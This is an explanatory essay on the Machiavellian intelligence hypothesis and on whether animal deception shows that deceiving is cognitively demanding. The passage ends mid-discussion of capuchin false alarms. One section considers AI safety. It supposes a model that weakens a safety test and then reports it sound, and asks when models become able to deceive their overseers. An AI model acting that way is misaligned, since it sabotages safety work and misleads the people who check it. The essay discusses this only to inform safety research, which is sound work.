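# The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis as evidence that deception is cognitively demanding

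## What the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis claims

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is an explanation of why monkeys, apes and humans became clever. According to the hypothesis, the hardest problems in a primate's life come from other members of its group, who want the same food, mates and rank, so natural selection favoured individuals that could outmanoeuvre them, and brains grew as a result. The name comes from Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance adviser of princes, whose maxims the primatologist Frans de Waal used in 1982 to explain chimpanzee alliances. The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten used the name as the title of a book in 1988. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is deception.

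A case from their own observations of chacma baboons, one of the numbered records in *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988), shows what they had in mind. ME, a male not yet fully grown, attacked a juvenile, which kept screaming as it ran after him. An adult male and several other adults ran over the hill, grunting aggressively. ME saw them coming, stood on his hind legs and stared into the distance across the valley. The newcomers stopped and looked the same way, and they did not threaten or attack him. The observers searched through binoculars and found no predator or other troop. The article opens with a less detailed version, in which a single pursuer stops to look and never resumes the chase. The two accounts may describe the same event or different ones, since Whiten and Byrne also recorded a second case of the same kind.

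*Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, by the psychologist Roger Thomas, objects that the baboon may have seen something the observers missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator, and that in either case it deceived nobody. Thomas also suggested that the "chase" was a game of follow-the-leader. That is hard to square with the fuller record, where adults arrive grunting after a juvenile's screams, though Thomas would reply that "aggressive" is itself an observer's inference. The possibility of an honest mistake is harder to dismiss, because no amount of care in watching a single incident can exclude it.

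Whiten and Byrne call behaviour like ME's tactical deception. By their definition, the act must belong to the animal's normal repertoire and usually be honest, as when baboons stand and scan the horizon because they have spotted danger. The animal must occasionally use the act in another context, where a companion who knows it is likely to misread it, and must gain from the misreading. Rarity matters because group members recognise one another and would soon ignore a baboon that gave false alarms every day. Flexibility matters because it separates tactical deception from camouflage and mimicry, where the false signal is a permanent feature of the body.

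This definition does not depend on what the deceiver thinks. Intentional deception is a narrower category, in which the actor represents what another individual believes or knows and aims to make that belief false or incomplete. ME's behaviour fits the first definition if the observers were right about the empty valley. It is far harder to tell whether it fits the second, and much of the dispute over how demanding deception is depends on the answer.

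### Why large brains need explaining

Primates have brains about twice the size of those of other mammals of similar build, according to *The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale*, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals use 3–4% of their resting metabolism on the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and adult humans 20–25%. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* reports higher shares for other animals (8% of daily energy in mice, 13% in monkeys) and the same range for people, so the figures for any one species are somewhat uncertain. A starving animal cannot reduce its brain's energy supply, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, and interruptions generally do lasting harm to cognition.

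Selection should shrink a large brain unless it brings enough benefit. Until the 1980s, researchers usually explained that benefit in terms of the physical world: finding food, remembering safe places, noticing danger and, in the human lineage, making tools. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes this as the consensus that he and Whiten set out to overturn, building on a handful of earlier papers. They proposed instead that intelligence helped individuals deal with other members of their social group. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival can learn to distrust a particular monkey. If cleverer individuals leave more offspring, each generation also faces cleverer competitors, and selection for intelligence can continue for as long as bodies can support it.

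That last condition makes it harder to infer a species' needs from the size of its brain. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, observe that larger brains are generally useful, which does not explain why they evolved in some classes of vertebrates and not in others. They look for the answer in the resources a larger brain requires and the constraints on its growth. A small brain may therefore mean that a species could not support a larger one, even though a larger one would have been useful.

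### Three claims under one name

People who cite the hypothesis often slide between three claims that need separate evidence:

- The difficulty claim: deceiving another individual takes a lot of cognition.
- The comparative claim: species with larger brains deceive more.
- The causal claim: the advantages of manipulating group members made primate brains grow.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. If primate brains grew because fruit is harder to find than leaves, deception could still be demanding, and the species with the largest brains might still deceive the most because they had spare cognitive capacity. The causal claim would then be false and the other two true. If a trick like ME's is a lucky accident that the animal remembers and repeats, no single act would be hard, but large-brained species might still deceive more because they remember more accidents or live in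 bigger groups with more companions to fool. Manipulation might also have enlarged brains mostly through its other forms, such as choosing allies and keeping track of who helped whom, with deception playing only a small part.

The causal claim, that manipulation made brains grow, gives anyone who accepts it some reason to think manipulation is demanding. If a small-brained monkey could deceive as well as a large-brained one, selection would not have favored the extra brain tissue, or at least not for deception. The comparative claim is the one researchers can check most directly, by counting.

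However, deception need not be difficult just because large brains require a lot of resources. Selection favors doing better than rivals, which can take a lot of resources even when the basic act is easy. Almost anyone can run, but beating other runners takes an unusual heart and lungs. Large brains could be evidence that deceiving wary, equally clever companions is hard, without ruling out that deceiving an unsuspecting one is easy.

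The direction of causation is also uncertain. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, stress that virtually all the studies in this field are correlational. They suspect that large groups are more likely to lead to Machiavellian behaviour, because they contain many individuals to exploit, than to result from it.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Many writers use "Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis" and "social brain hypothesis" almost interchangeably. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats the Machiavellian hypothesis as the leading version of the social brain hypothesis. Byrne uses his label to cover friendship, reconciliation after fights and support for kin as well as deceit. He notes that Machiavelli advised princes to be kind and cooperative only as long as it benefited them.

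Dunbar and Shultz distinguish the Machiavellian hypothesis more sharply from the social brain hypothesis. In their account, the Machiavellian hypothesis starts from competition, with group members stealing food and mates from one another, and tactical deception defines it. The social brain hypothesis covers all the demands of group life. Their strict version of it starts from an outside threat, chiefly predators, which primates meet by living together, and holds that large brains serve to keep the group together. One of their examples involves no rivalry. Some members need to keep feeding while others want to rest, and the group drifts apart unless somebody gives way. Giving way means suppressing a strong impulse, which may well take brain power but doesn't require deceiving anyone.

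A brain that grew to coordinate companions would be poor evidence of how hard it is to deceive them, so evidence for the social brain hypothesis does not automatically support the narrower, competitive one.

People also confuse the hypothesis with Machiavellianism, a personality trait that psychologists measure. Byrne describes the trait as an ability to detach oneself from conventional morality and emotion in order to deceive and manipulate others. The trait concerns differences between people, while the hypothesis concerns why whole lineages became intelligent. A person can score high on the trait without being especially clever.

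### Measuring brains and comparing species

Larger animals have larger brains, so a raw comparison between a gorilla and a small monkey would mostly reflect the difference in their body sizes. Relative brain size corrects for this. Researchers plot brain size against body size for many species on logarithmic axes, where the points fall roughly along a straight line, and use that line to estimate the typical brain size for a given body mass. The expected brain size for body mass $M$ is $aM^b$, with $a$ and $b$ estimated from the data. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is the actual brain size divided by the expected one, so a species with an EQ of 1.5 has a brain 50% larger than expected for its body mass.

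Byrne thinks many people misread EQ. Suppose two species both have an EQ of 1.5, but one has an expected brain weight of 10 grams and the other 200. The first has 5 grams of tissue beyond expectation and the second has 100, which could mean many more neurons. He takes EQ as a sign of the burden a species has borne to have a larger brain, and so of how strongly selection favored one. To judge computing power, he prefers the absolute number of neurons and the connections between them. The measure a study uses can therefore affect its result.

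Another common measure is the neocortex ratio. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and the ratio is its volume divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. A brain with 60 cubic centimetres of neocortex and 30 of other tissue has a ratio of 2. The measure appeals to primatologists because, as Dunbar and Shultz note, growth of the neocortex accounts for most of the primates' unusual brain size. It is still a proxy, and Byrne warns that no part of the brain is devoted solely to thinking and that researchers have no principled way to subtract the tissue that handles sensation and runs the body.

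Researchers compare brain measures with a species' deception rate, which is the number of reported deceptions adjusted for how much people have studied that species. Without the adjustment, the number would partly reflect observation time, which varies greatly between species.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, wanting, knowing and believing to others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. ME may have stood up and stared in the expectation that the pursuers would conclude that danger was near, or may only have learned that doing so tends to end a chase, which requires no theory of mind. An observer would see the same behaviour in either case. Byrne holds that most records of primate deception need only the simpler explanation, along with a good memory for companions and the ability to learn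 a tactic in very few trials. If he is right, deception demands considerable cognition, but of a more widespread kind than mind-reading.

An ordinary regression treats each data point as independent, but closely related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. If one ancestral monkey had both a large brain and a habit of deceiving, and left ten descendant species, an ordinary regression would count that single coincidence ten times. A phylogenetic regression uses the family tree to work out how much resemblance to expect from shared ancestry alone, and discounts the evidence accordingly. Roughly, it tests whether brain size and deception changed together repeatedly on separate branches. It cannot by itself establish that one trait caused the other.

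### Why the question arises for AI

Developers want AI models to do demanding work, including AI safety research, and they have to decide how far to trust the results. One worry is strategic deception, in which a system chooses to mislead people to achieve its own goal. For instance, a model might weaken a safety test and then report that the test is sound.

If deception is hard, models could go through a period of development when they do highly useful work but can't yet deceive the people checking it. Developers could rely on them more heavily during that period, and would badly want to know whether a given model was still in it. If deception is easy, the period may be short or nonexistent, and a model capable enough to be useful would already be able to mislead.

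The primate evidence may help show whether the ability to deceive develops before or after the ability to do useful work. Evidence that deception is hard helps answer this question only if "hard" means harder than the useful work. Designing a good experiment is also difficult, and if a false report that satisfies a supervisor takes less skill than a true and valuable one, deception could be very demanding and still develop first.

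## The case that deception is demanding

Researchers who think deception is cognitively demanding usually begin with how hard it is to live in a group. Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, gave an early version of the argument in 1966. She found that lemurs, whose branch of the primates separated early from the monkeys and apes, lived in monkey-like troops and learned from one another, yet handled objects much less skilfully than monkeys do. She concluded that social life came first in primate evolution and that primate intelligence developed within it. However, living lemurs are only a stand-in for the ancestors she had in mind, and if life in a troop makes primates clever, it is unclear why it did so little for lemurs.

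### Why apes seem cleverer than they need to be

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, came to a similar view by asking why apes seemed cleverer than they needed to be, and credited Jolly in a postscript with anticipating several of his points. He began with a story that Henry Ford supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find parts of the Model T that never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered worse ones. Humphrey expected natural selection to limit excess ability in the same way, so that no animal would be much cleverer than its life required. Apes seemed to be an exception because they reasoned impressively in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using that full capacity on a practical problem, and the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play.

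His solution depends on distinguishing two levels of intelligence. With the lower level, an animal can expect something because similar things have happened before. It needs the higher level, which he called creative, to work out what will follow from a combination of events it has never met. Finding food mostly takes the lower level. Chimpanzees, for example, fish for termites by pushing probes into the mounds. When the researcher Geza Teleki tried this, he found no way to work out beforehand which probe to use or how to twist it, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey.

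Companions are harder to deal with than termites because they respond. A routine that worked yesterday may fail today if a companion has learned from it. Humphrey thought social primates had to be "calculating beings", who estimate what others will do from ambiguous evidence that keeps changing, partly because of their own actions. He compared this to chess, where each move allows several replies, so the possible sequences multiply as a player looks further ahead. An animal that considered three options at each of four steps would have 81 sequences to compare.

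The argument works by elimination, so it depends on Humphrey's belief that field researchers had not overlooked difficult practical reasoning. He also admitted that some species did not fit. Wolves have complex societies but perhaps too little intelligence to match, and orang-utans are clever but mostly solitary. To test the idea, he wanted a laboratory measure of social skill, and suggested pairing the animal with a computer-controlled "social robot" that adjusted its behaviour as the animal's changed.

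Humphrey was explaining social intelligence in general. He proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together, and he thought that sympathy limits how selfishly social animals behave. These claims do not establish that deceiving a companion is one of the more demanding social behaviors.

### Self-control

Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), an account of a captive colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands, provided some vivid cases. In one, a male called Luit was courting a female when Nikkie, the top-ranking male, stood up about 50 metres away. Luit moved a few paces from the female and sat down with his back to Nikkie, who came slowly towards him, picking up a heavy stone on the way. Luit kept glancing round at Nikkie and then down at his own erection, and he turned and walked towards Nikkie only after it had gone. Whiten and Byrne, who included the case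 in their 1988 collection, thought the repeated checking was the important detail. An ape that only turned its back might have wanted to avoid looking at a rival, but Luit seemed to be keeping track of what Nikkie would see.

In a commentary that accompanied the 1988 article, de Waal argued that such behaviour is difficult because a chimpanzee's emotions show in its face and body, and it has to suppress them before it can mislead anyone. One male, sitting with his back to a challenger, grinned nervously and pushed his lips back over his teeth with his fingers. He did this three times before the grin stayed away, then turned to face his rival. De Waal later looked hard for similar behaviour in rhesus monkeys and found very little. The monkeys reacted almost at once, without time to reconsider.

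De Waal's comparison of two species is more useful than a comparison of reports from different observers, because the same person judged both species with the same willingness to see deceit. Whiten and Byrne still wondered whether people think the species they know best is the brightest. Shirley Strum, who had spent years with baboons, thought baboons were the more accomplished deceivers.

De Waal remarked that animals would find it easy to withhold their intentions and emotions if they were cold machines. If he was right, deception is hard for animals partly because their bodies reveal these involuntarily. That part of the difficulty is a poor guide to how hard deception is for AI systems, which have no involuntary facial expressions to hide.

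### A catalogue of tricks

Most primatologists had seen only a few possible deceptions each and were reluctant to publish them, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, chosen mainly from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society. They asked for examples of behaviour that fitted their 1985 definition of tactical deception. They collected 75 records and kept the doubtful ones so that critics could argue over them.

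The critics also argued over the definition. Robert Mitchell, a psychologist, pointed out that false alarms need not be rare if ignoring a true one could be fatal, and that some birds give more false alarms than true ones. Whiten and Byrne agreed and dropped the requirements that deception be rare and that the victim be familiar. A baboon that must not deceive too often has to judge when a trick is worth using, but a bird needs much less judgement if its companions can never safely ignore its alarms.

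They sorted the records into five classes and thirteen subclasses by what the deceiver achieved. They also asked what an animal would have to represent about others to deceive them on purpose (last column of the table).

| Class | Subclasses | Example | What a deliberate deceiver would represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hiding from view; keeping quiet; not looking at something desirable | Geladas that mate in secret leave out their usual loud calls | What another can see or hear; for not looking, that others follow its gaze |
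| Distraction | Looking away; looking away and calling; leading others away; grooming or other intimate contact | Figan, a chimpanzee, leads a group away from bananas and returns alone | Where another's attention is, and what would hold or move it |
| Creating an image | Seeming harmless; seeming friendly | Yeroen, a chimpanzee with a hurt hand, limps only where his rival can see him | How another interprets its behaviour |
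| Using a third party as a tool | Misleading a helper about its own dealings with the target; misleading a helper about someone else's dealings with the target; misleading the target about its dealings with the tool | A young baboon screams beside a feeding female, and an adult male drives her off | What one individual makes of an interaction between two others |
| Deflection | Turning the target towards a bystander | A young macaque, surprised at a feeding place by a senior male, attacks a nearby female, and the senior male joins the chase | The same, and which bystander would draw the target away |

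The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared such demands using a scale he called orders of intentionality. An animal with first-order intentionality has beliefs and desires about the world, such as wanting a rival to leave. At the second order, it has beliefs or desires about another's mental states, such as wanting the rival not to see something. At the third order, it takes into account what another animal is working out about the first animal's mind. Whiten and Byrne put deliberately hiding behind an object at the second order. An animal that keeps its eyes off food because others would follow its gaze would be at the third.

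The number of animals involved is a less reliable guide to difficulty. In one baboon record, a juvenile, PA, approached a female feeding on a patch of loosened turf and screamed, although the female had made no threat. The group's adult male ran over, the female retreated and PA got the food. PA did this three times within minutes, and the third time the male chased the female for 20 metres and jumped on her. In all three records of this tactic, PA screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not have seen that nothing had happened. PA seemed sensitive to what a helper would conclude. But Suzanne Chevalier-Skolnikoff, who graded the records on a scale of infant development, thought that tactics like this probably required only experimenting with one individual's effect on another, not insight. Chimpanzees had supplied examples of nine of the thirteen subclasses,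 but none that involved a third party.

Whiten and Byrne looked at whether a deceiver adjusted to the other animal's mental state across many different physical arrangements, because they did not think the outcome of a deception could show what thinking produced it. A monkey tracks another's attention, for example, if attention is the only common factor it adjusts to when the other's eyes, head and body vary widely. Whiten and Byrne applied the same standard to computers. A program that held a convincing conversation by following if-then rules would be performing a trick, and they would credit it with second-order intentionality only if it computed what its user knew, believed and wanted.

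### The baboon behind the rock and the gorilla at the vine

Hans Kummer watched from a low cliff as an adult female in a resting group of hamadryas baboons took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, still seated, to a place behind a rock half a metre high. There she began to groom a male who was not fully grown, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where the leader lay, he could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her face or arms, and the younger male was bent over out of sight. Kummer would have thought the arrangement accidental if she had not moved so slowly.

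Whiten and Byrne regarded this as good evidence of second-order intentionality, because the female's posture seemed to fit what the leader could see. They rejected the simpler idea that she moved until she could not see him, but the record does not really exclude it. If the leader couldn't see her face, she presumably couldn't see him either, so the simple rule would have left her in much the same spot. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested another alternative, that she understood a line of sight as a physical thing that a rock can block. On his view, she need not have thought about the leader's mind, just as a hunting animal can stay downwind without thinking about its prey's mind. It would have helped to know whether she moved again when the leader did, though that would not have ruled out Bennett's alternative.

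The other record comes from Dian Fossey, who studied mountain gorillas. A gorilla she called S was walking along a narrow trail with four others behind her. S looked up into a tree and spotted a clump of vine that Fossey described as "nearly obscured". Without glancing at the others, she sat down beside the trail and groomed herself intently until they had all passed out of sight. She then climbed the tree, broke off the vine, ate it hastily on the trail and ran to catch up.

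If S kept her eyes off the vine because the others would have followed her gaze, she was reasoning at the third order. Whiten and Byrne acknowledged that the evidence did not establish this. S may have responded only to the others' presence, since a gorilla that had lost food to companions before could have learned to wait until they had gone. To show more than that, an observer would need to see her look freely at the vine whenever their backs were turned.

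Humphrey, whose essay had done much for the theory, doubted that Fossey could know S had noticed the vine before she sat down, except by working backwards from what S did later. He also distrusted Fossey's judgement because she identified so closely with the gorillas. In her other record, a gorilla built six nests, each a little closer to an infant it wanted to reach, and Humphrey had watched Fossey build nests herself as a way of approaching a group. Whiten and Byrne replied that S's waiting beside the vine and rushing to it as soon as the others left was evidence that S had seen it, and that Fossey might have learned the nest trick from a gorilla. Their argument about the vine is convincing, but the nests are weaker evidence because, as they accepted, a gorilla torn between approaching and retreating might build them out of nervousness.

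Humphrey objected partly on the grounds that deceit is too mentally demanding to assume without good evidence. He quoted George Eliot's remark in *The Mill on the Floss* that schemes to gain a selfish end "demand too intense a mental action for many of our fellow-parishioners". If people find deliberate deception difficult, that is also a reason to be cautious about attributing it to a gorilla.

### Which primates deceive

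The 1988 catalogue lists examples of all thirteen subclasses of deception for baboons, macaques and their close relatives, but of only two for gorillas. However, 59 of the researchers who received the questionnaire studied the baboon group, and only seven studied lemurs and similar primates. Three of those seven replied, and all said they had seen no deception. One added that he did not consider ring-tailed lemurs intelligent enough for it, an opinion that might make an observer less likely to notice it. Whiten and Byrne drew no conclusion about lemurs, but they mentioned that other researchers had reported similar behaviour in birds and mantis shrimps, and thought it would be surprising if a primate were incapable of it.

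In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, Byrne and Whiten (1992) used a larger catalogue of deception records and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group. They still had no records from the strepsirhines, the branch that includes lemurs and lorises. Baboons had more records than expected for the amount they had been studied, and chimpanzees had the largest excess. Records in which one animal seemed to attribute intentions to another came chiefly from great apes, especially chimpanzees.

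This is the pattern to expect if deception requires intelligence and its most sophisticated forms require thinking about other minds. The adjustment corrects for some species having been studied more than others, the most obvious problem with the 1988 comparison, but not for differences in the opportunity to deceive. Whiten and Byrne had noted that chimpanzees live in fluid groups where an animal can slip away and profit from a trick, whereas gorillas live in stable families. Marmosets and gibbons usually live in small family groups that depend on cooperation, so they may seldom gain by deceiving one another. Records of wild behaviour also don't show directly what a deceiver understands, so later researchers ran experiments on apes. Byrne and Nadia Corp compared deception with brain size in 2004.

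### Are anecdotes evidence?

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Roger Thomas, who doubted that the baboon ME had deceived anyone, also objected to the wording of the records. De Waal described two chimpanzees as courting "surreptitiously", and Thomas asked how someone who had already inferred secrecy could fail to see deception in what came next. In another record, female baboons "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when their real interest is her infant. Without the inferences, the record describes a female grooming a mother and then sniffing, touching or holding the infant. The observer who sent in the record doubted that experienced mothers were fooled.

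Thomas had argued that an observer can never be sure of having noticed everything relevant. Whiten and Byrne replied that an experimenter can never be sure of having controlled every relevant variable either, and they thought Thomas was asking for something no science could deliver. The psychologist Emil Menzel added that all the evidence he had seen for deceit in presidents, kings and dictators was anecdotal too. Menzel's point is a fair reply to a complete ban on anecdotes, though we can also question other people, and we know from our own experience what lying is like.

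Irwin Bernstein's objection is harder to answer. He imagined a questionnaire asking for dreams about accidents that later happened. The many replies would show nothing, because nobody would write in about the dreams that did not come true. Whiten and Byrne had seen the problem and proposed a solution. In one of their records, a female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched his antelope carcass. They suggested that if she spends one minute in a thousand grooming him that way, there is a one in a thousand chance that she was doing so at that moment by coincidence.

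The figure was only an illustration, and it covers a single opportunity. If primatologists watched 10,000 minutes in which a female could have profited in this way, they should expect about ten coincidences, and they would write down those ten. The calculation therefore works only if observers also record the minutes when nothing happened. Whiten and Byrne asked for such background data and accepted that anecdotes could only be a starting point for systematic work.

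Dennett noticed that collecting more cases brings its own difficulty, because a trick used once may be luck and one used often looks like a habit. He thought the best sign of intelligence would be a deceiver changing its methods as its victims caught on. An observer could see this only by following individuals for a long time. One case from a feeding station in Gombe, Tanzania, comes close. A chimpanzee was alone when a metal box of bananas opened. When another approached, the first closed the box, walked off and sat down as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee opened the box again, the newcomer came out and took the bananas.

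The second animal seems to have suspected a trick and answered it with another. Mitchell thought it might only have found the first one's behaviour odd and waited to see what would happen. That would still take some flexibility, but the chimpanzee would not need to have thought about what the other knew. Byrnit later concluded that learning often explains such anecdotes as well as theory of mind does, and that more of them would not change this. The records are better evidence that primates mislead one another than that they understand how the deception works.

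### Is deception harder than honest manoeuvring?

Strum supported collecting the records but questioned the focus on deception. Baboons also get their way through complicated strategies that mislead nobody, and she thought those could reveal just as much about whether an animal represents the minds of others. She wanted researchers to ask whether an animal achieved its goal by tailoring its behaviour to another's state of mind, even if it deceived nobody. In 1997 she extended the criticism to the hypothesis's name, in a chapter with Deborah Forster and Edwin Hutchins on why Machiavellian intelligence may not be Machiavellian.

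Whiten and Byrne agreed that deception is only one part of social manipulation, which protects the broad theory but weakens the claim about deception. If forming an alliance or winning back a friend takes as much intelligence as deceiving a rival, large brains and complicated societies are not evidence that deception is especially difficult. Deception might still be harder because a deceiver has to keep track of both how things are and how they appear to the victim, and hide any sign of the difference, while an honest strategist can usually let the two match. This is a plausible reason to think deception is more demanding, but the catalogue contains no comparison that tests it.

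### The argument in steps

The first six steps below combine claims by Jolly, Humphrey, de Waal, Whiten and Byrne. The last two extend the argument to AI, which these researchers did not do.

1. Brains are expensive, so natural selection does not maintain much more intelligence than an animal's life calls for.
2. Finding food and avoiding danger are mostly matters of learned routine, and do not call for the creative intelligence that apes display in laboratories.
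3. Dealing with companions does call for it, because companions learn and change their behaviour in response.
4. Deceiving a companion makes heavy use of this intelligence. The deceiver must suppress whatever would give it away and choose a moment when the act is believable. In the most sophisticated cases, it must also represent what the companion sees or thinks.
5. Deception should therefore be most common and most sophisticated in the cleverest primates. Researchers have found no cases in lemurs and their relatives, many in baboons and most in chimpanzees, with signs of mind-reading mainly in great apes.
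6. Competent deception therefore requires considerable cognitive ability.
7. AI models acquire abilities roughly in order of cognitive difficulty, and much useful work is less difficult than competent deception.
8. AI models will therefore probably become very useful before they can deceive competently.

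## The case that deception is cheap

People who think deception takes little intelligence reject the fourth step of that argument, that deceiving a companion makes heavy use of intelligence. They point to animals with small brains, or with brains very unlike a primate's, that regularly mislead others and benefit from it. Like Whiten and Byrne, *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (Oesch, 2016) defines deception without reference to the deceiver's thoughts. A signal is deceptive when the sender benefits because the usual link between the signal and the world has broken down.

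### Grades of deception

One way to grade deceptions is by how the false signal comes to fit its victim. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) mentions the anglerfish and the spider in the table below, and *Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler, 2009) describes the squirrel.

| Grade | How the signal comes to fit the victim | Example |
|---|---|---|
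| Fixed mimicry | Natural selection shapes the body | An anglerfish grows a lure that attracts prey |
| Evolved behaviour | Natural selection ties an act to a situation | After mating, a male Formosan squirrel gives calls that match its alarm for ground predators, and other squirrels react as if there were one |
| Learned tactic | The animal repeats what has worked | A *Portia* spider fakes vibrations on another spider's web and keeps to those that work |
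| Intentional deception | The deceiver works out what the victim will believe | A family going on holiday leaves a light on so that burglars will think somebody is at home |

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spider that eats other spiders, some of them larger and more venomous than itself. In *Spider flexibly chooses aggressive mimicry signals for different prey by trial and error* (1993), Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox found that *Portia* tries different signals and repeats one that gets the right response. A spider can therefore fit its deception to a particular victim without having any idea what the victim believes.

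Moser and colleagues note that predators that mimic only through behaviour are much rarer than those with deceptive bodies, and that researchers have consistently documented purely behavioural mimicry in only a few species. If it were easy, we might expect it to be more common. But it could also be rare because it seldom benefits the predator, since prey that meet too many false signals stop responding to them.

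*Tactical deception in cephalopods* similarly separates deception that relies on fixed patterns or conditioning from deception that an animal adapts to its observer's identity, perspective or inferred goals. It suggests keeping the term "tactical deception" for cases that rely on higher-level thinking. Whiten and Byrne's definition is broader and covers learned tactics too. A researcher who uses the narrower definition will find that tactical deception is demanding partly because that definition excludes the easy cases.

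### Why false alarms work so well

Most of the careful field studies concern false alarms, which are unusually easy to get away with because, as Mitchell noted, ignoring a true alarm could be fatal. Suppose a bird loses food worth $c$ when it flees, and would lose $D$ on average by ignoring a true alarm. If a proportion $p$ of alarms are true, the bird does better to flee whenever $pD > c$, or $p > c/D$. If ignoring a true alarm is 1,000 times as bad as losing the food, the bird should flee as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is true.

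A false alarm also exploits an existing response. Listeners flee because honest alarms have saved them or their ancestors, so the caller only has to give the alarm near another animal's food.

### Drongos

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that weighs about 50 grams, less than a macaque's brain. *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The drongos spend over a quarter of their time following other species, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers. They give genuine alarms when they see predators, so the other animals come to rely on them and spend less time keeping watch. When one of these animals finds something large to eat, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food while the animal runs for cover. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight. Flower's earlier study of 50 drongos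 over eleven months found that half of the thefts involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*.

Each drongo has between 9 and 32 kinds of alarm call. Flower and colleagues counted 51 kinds of call used in false alarms across the population, six of them the drongos' own and 45 copied from other species. They watched 688 attempted thefts over 847.5 hours. Drongos that could copy the alarm of a victim's species used it more often against that species than against others.

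Two playback experiments tested whether this variety helps. In one, the researchers gave food to 20 babblers and played each four drongo calls at 20-minute intervals: a territorial call, a drongo's own alarm, a copied starling alarm and a copied babbler alarm. The babblers took longer to go back to feeding after either copied alarm than after the drongo's own, but the copied babbler alarm delayed them no longer than the copied starling alarm. In the other experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms in a row. Their response weakened when all three were the same, but not when the third was different.

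Flower and colleagues then looked at 151 occasions when a wild drongo tried to rob the same target again. The drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and they were more likely to do so if the previous attempt had failed. After a failure, those that changed their call succeeded more often than those that did not. This result comes from only 60 attempts and barely reaches statistical significance, so the playback experiments are stronger evidence that varying the call works.

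A drongo might do all this by keeping a rough record of how well each call has worked. Suppose it expects call A to succeed 60% of the time and call B 50%, and moves its estimate three-tenths of the way towards each new result. If it tries A and fails, its estimate for A falls from 0.60 to $0.60 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.60) = 0.42$. B now looks better, so the drongo switches. An observer would think it had realised that the babbler no longer believed A, but it has only kept track of its own successes. These numbers are invented, and drongos need not do arithmetic, but many kinds of animals learn in roughly this way.

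Flower and colleagues noted that other researchers had taken flexible deception as evidence of something like theory of mind, but argued that similar behaviour in different species need not have the same cause. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that the drongos could show how apparently complex behaviour arises from simple mechanisms. Nathan Emery, who studies bird intelligence, said in the same article that the drongos' behaviour is "not trivial", because they use calls that evolved for one purpose to achieve another. Both may be right, since learning which of a dozen or more calls will scare which species takes a good memory, even if it doesn't take mind-reading.

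### Cuttlefish

The last common ancestor of cuttlefish and primates lived more than 500 million years ago. Male mourning cuttlefish court females by displaying a male pattern on their skin. *It pays to cheat* (Brown, Garwood and Williamson, 2012) found that a male between a receptive female and a single rival sometimes shows the male pattern on the side facing the female and a female pattern on the side facing the rival. The rival then leaves the courtship alone. Males did this 39% of the time in that arrangement and never in any other. The Royal Society's *Why it pays to cheat when courting a cuttlefish* (2012) adds that the team saw the behaviour in the laboratory and in the sea. *Dynamic Courtship Signals and Mate Preferences in Sepia plangon* reports it again in five small males, each between a female and a larger rival.

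Brown thought the selectivity was a sign of intelligence. According to National Geographic's *Cuttlefish woos female and dupes male with split personality skin*, males don't try the trick in front of two rivals, who would be more likely to notice and attack. With one rival and two females, they court both females, possibly because they can't aim the right pattern at all three.

Two simple rules would produce the basic display: court any female you can see, and look like a female to any larger male. A cuttlefish that can control the two sides of its skin separately would show both patterns at once when it had a female on one side and a larger male on the other. The rules would need an exception for a second rival, but adding one requires much less than a theory of what rivals think. The trial and error may also have taken place over generations, with males that used the display at the wrong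 moment leaving fewer offspring. Records of when males use the display can't show whether they learned it, inherited it or worked it out.

The cuttlefish is better evidence that deception can evolve in animals only distantly related to primates than that a small brain is enough for it, because cephalopods have the largest brains of any invertebrates. Brown and colleagues concluded that social life played a key role in the evolution of cephalopod cognition, which extends the Machiavellian hypothesis instead of undermining it.

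### Capuchins

Wheeler studied primates, so his work bears more directly on Whiten and Byrne's records. He worked with a group of 23 to 28 tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. Capuchins give a "hiccup" call when they see wild cats or snakes, and repeat it quickly if the danger is urgent. Wheeler hung wooden platforms from trees, put pieces of banana on one to six of them, and had observers follow one or two monkeys at a time until the food was gone.

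Wheeler counted urgent hiccups as deceptive only if he could rule out the obvious honest explanations. There had to be no predator or anything that looked like one, no alarm from another monkey in the previous minute, and no attack on the caller. The caller also had to show no other sign of fear, such as suddenly scanning the ground. These criteria partly answer Thomas's worry about honest mistakes. Wheeler also counted the follows in which nothing happened, which answers Bernstein's objection to anecdotes.

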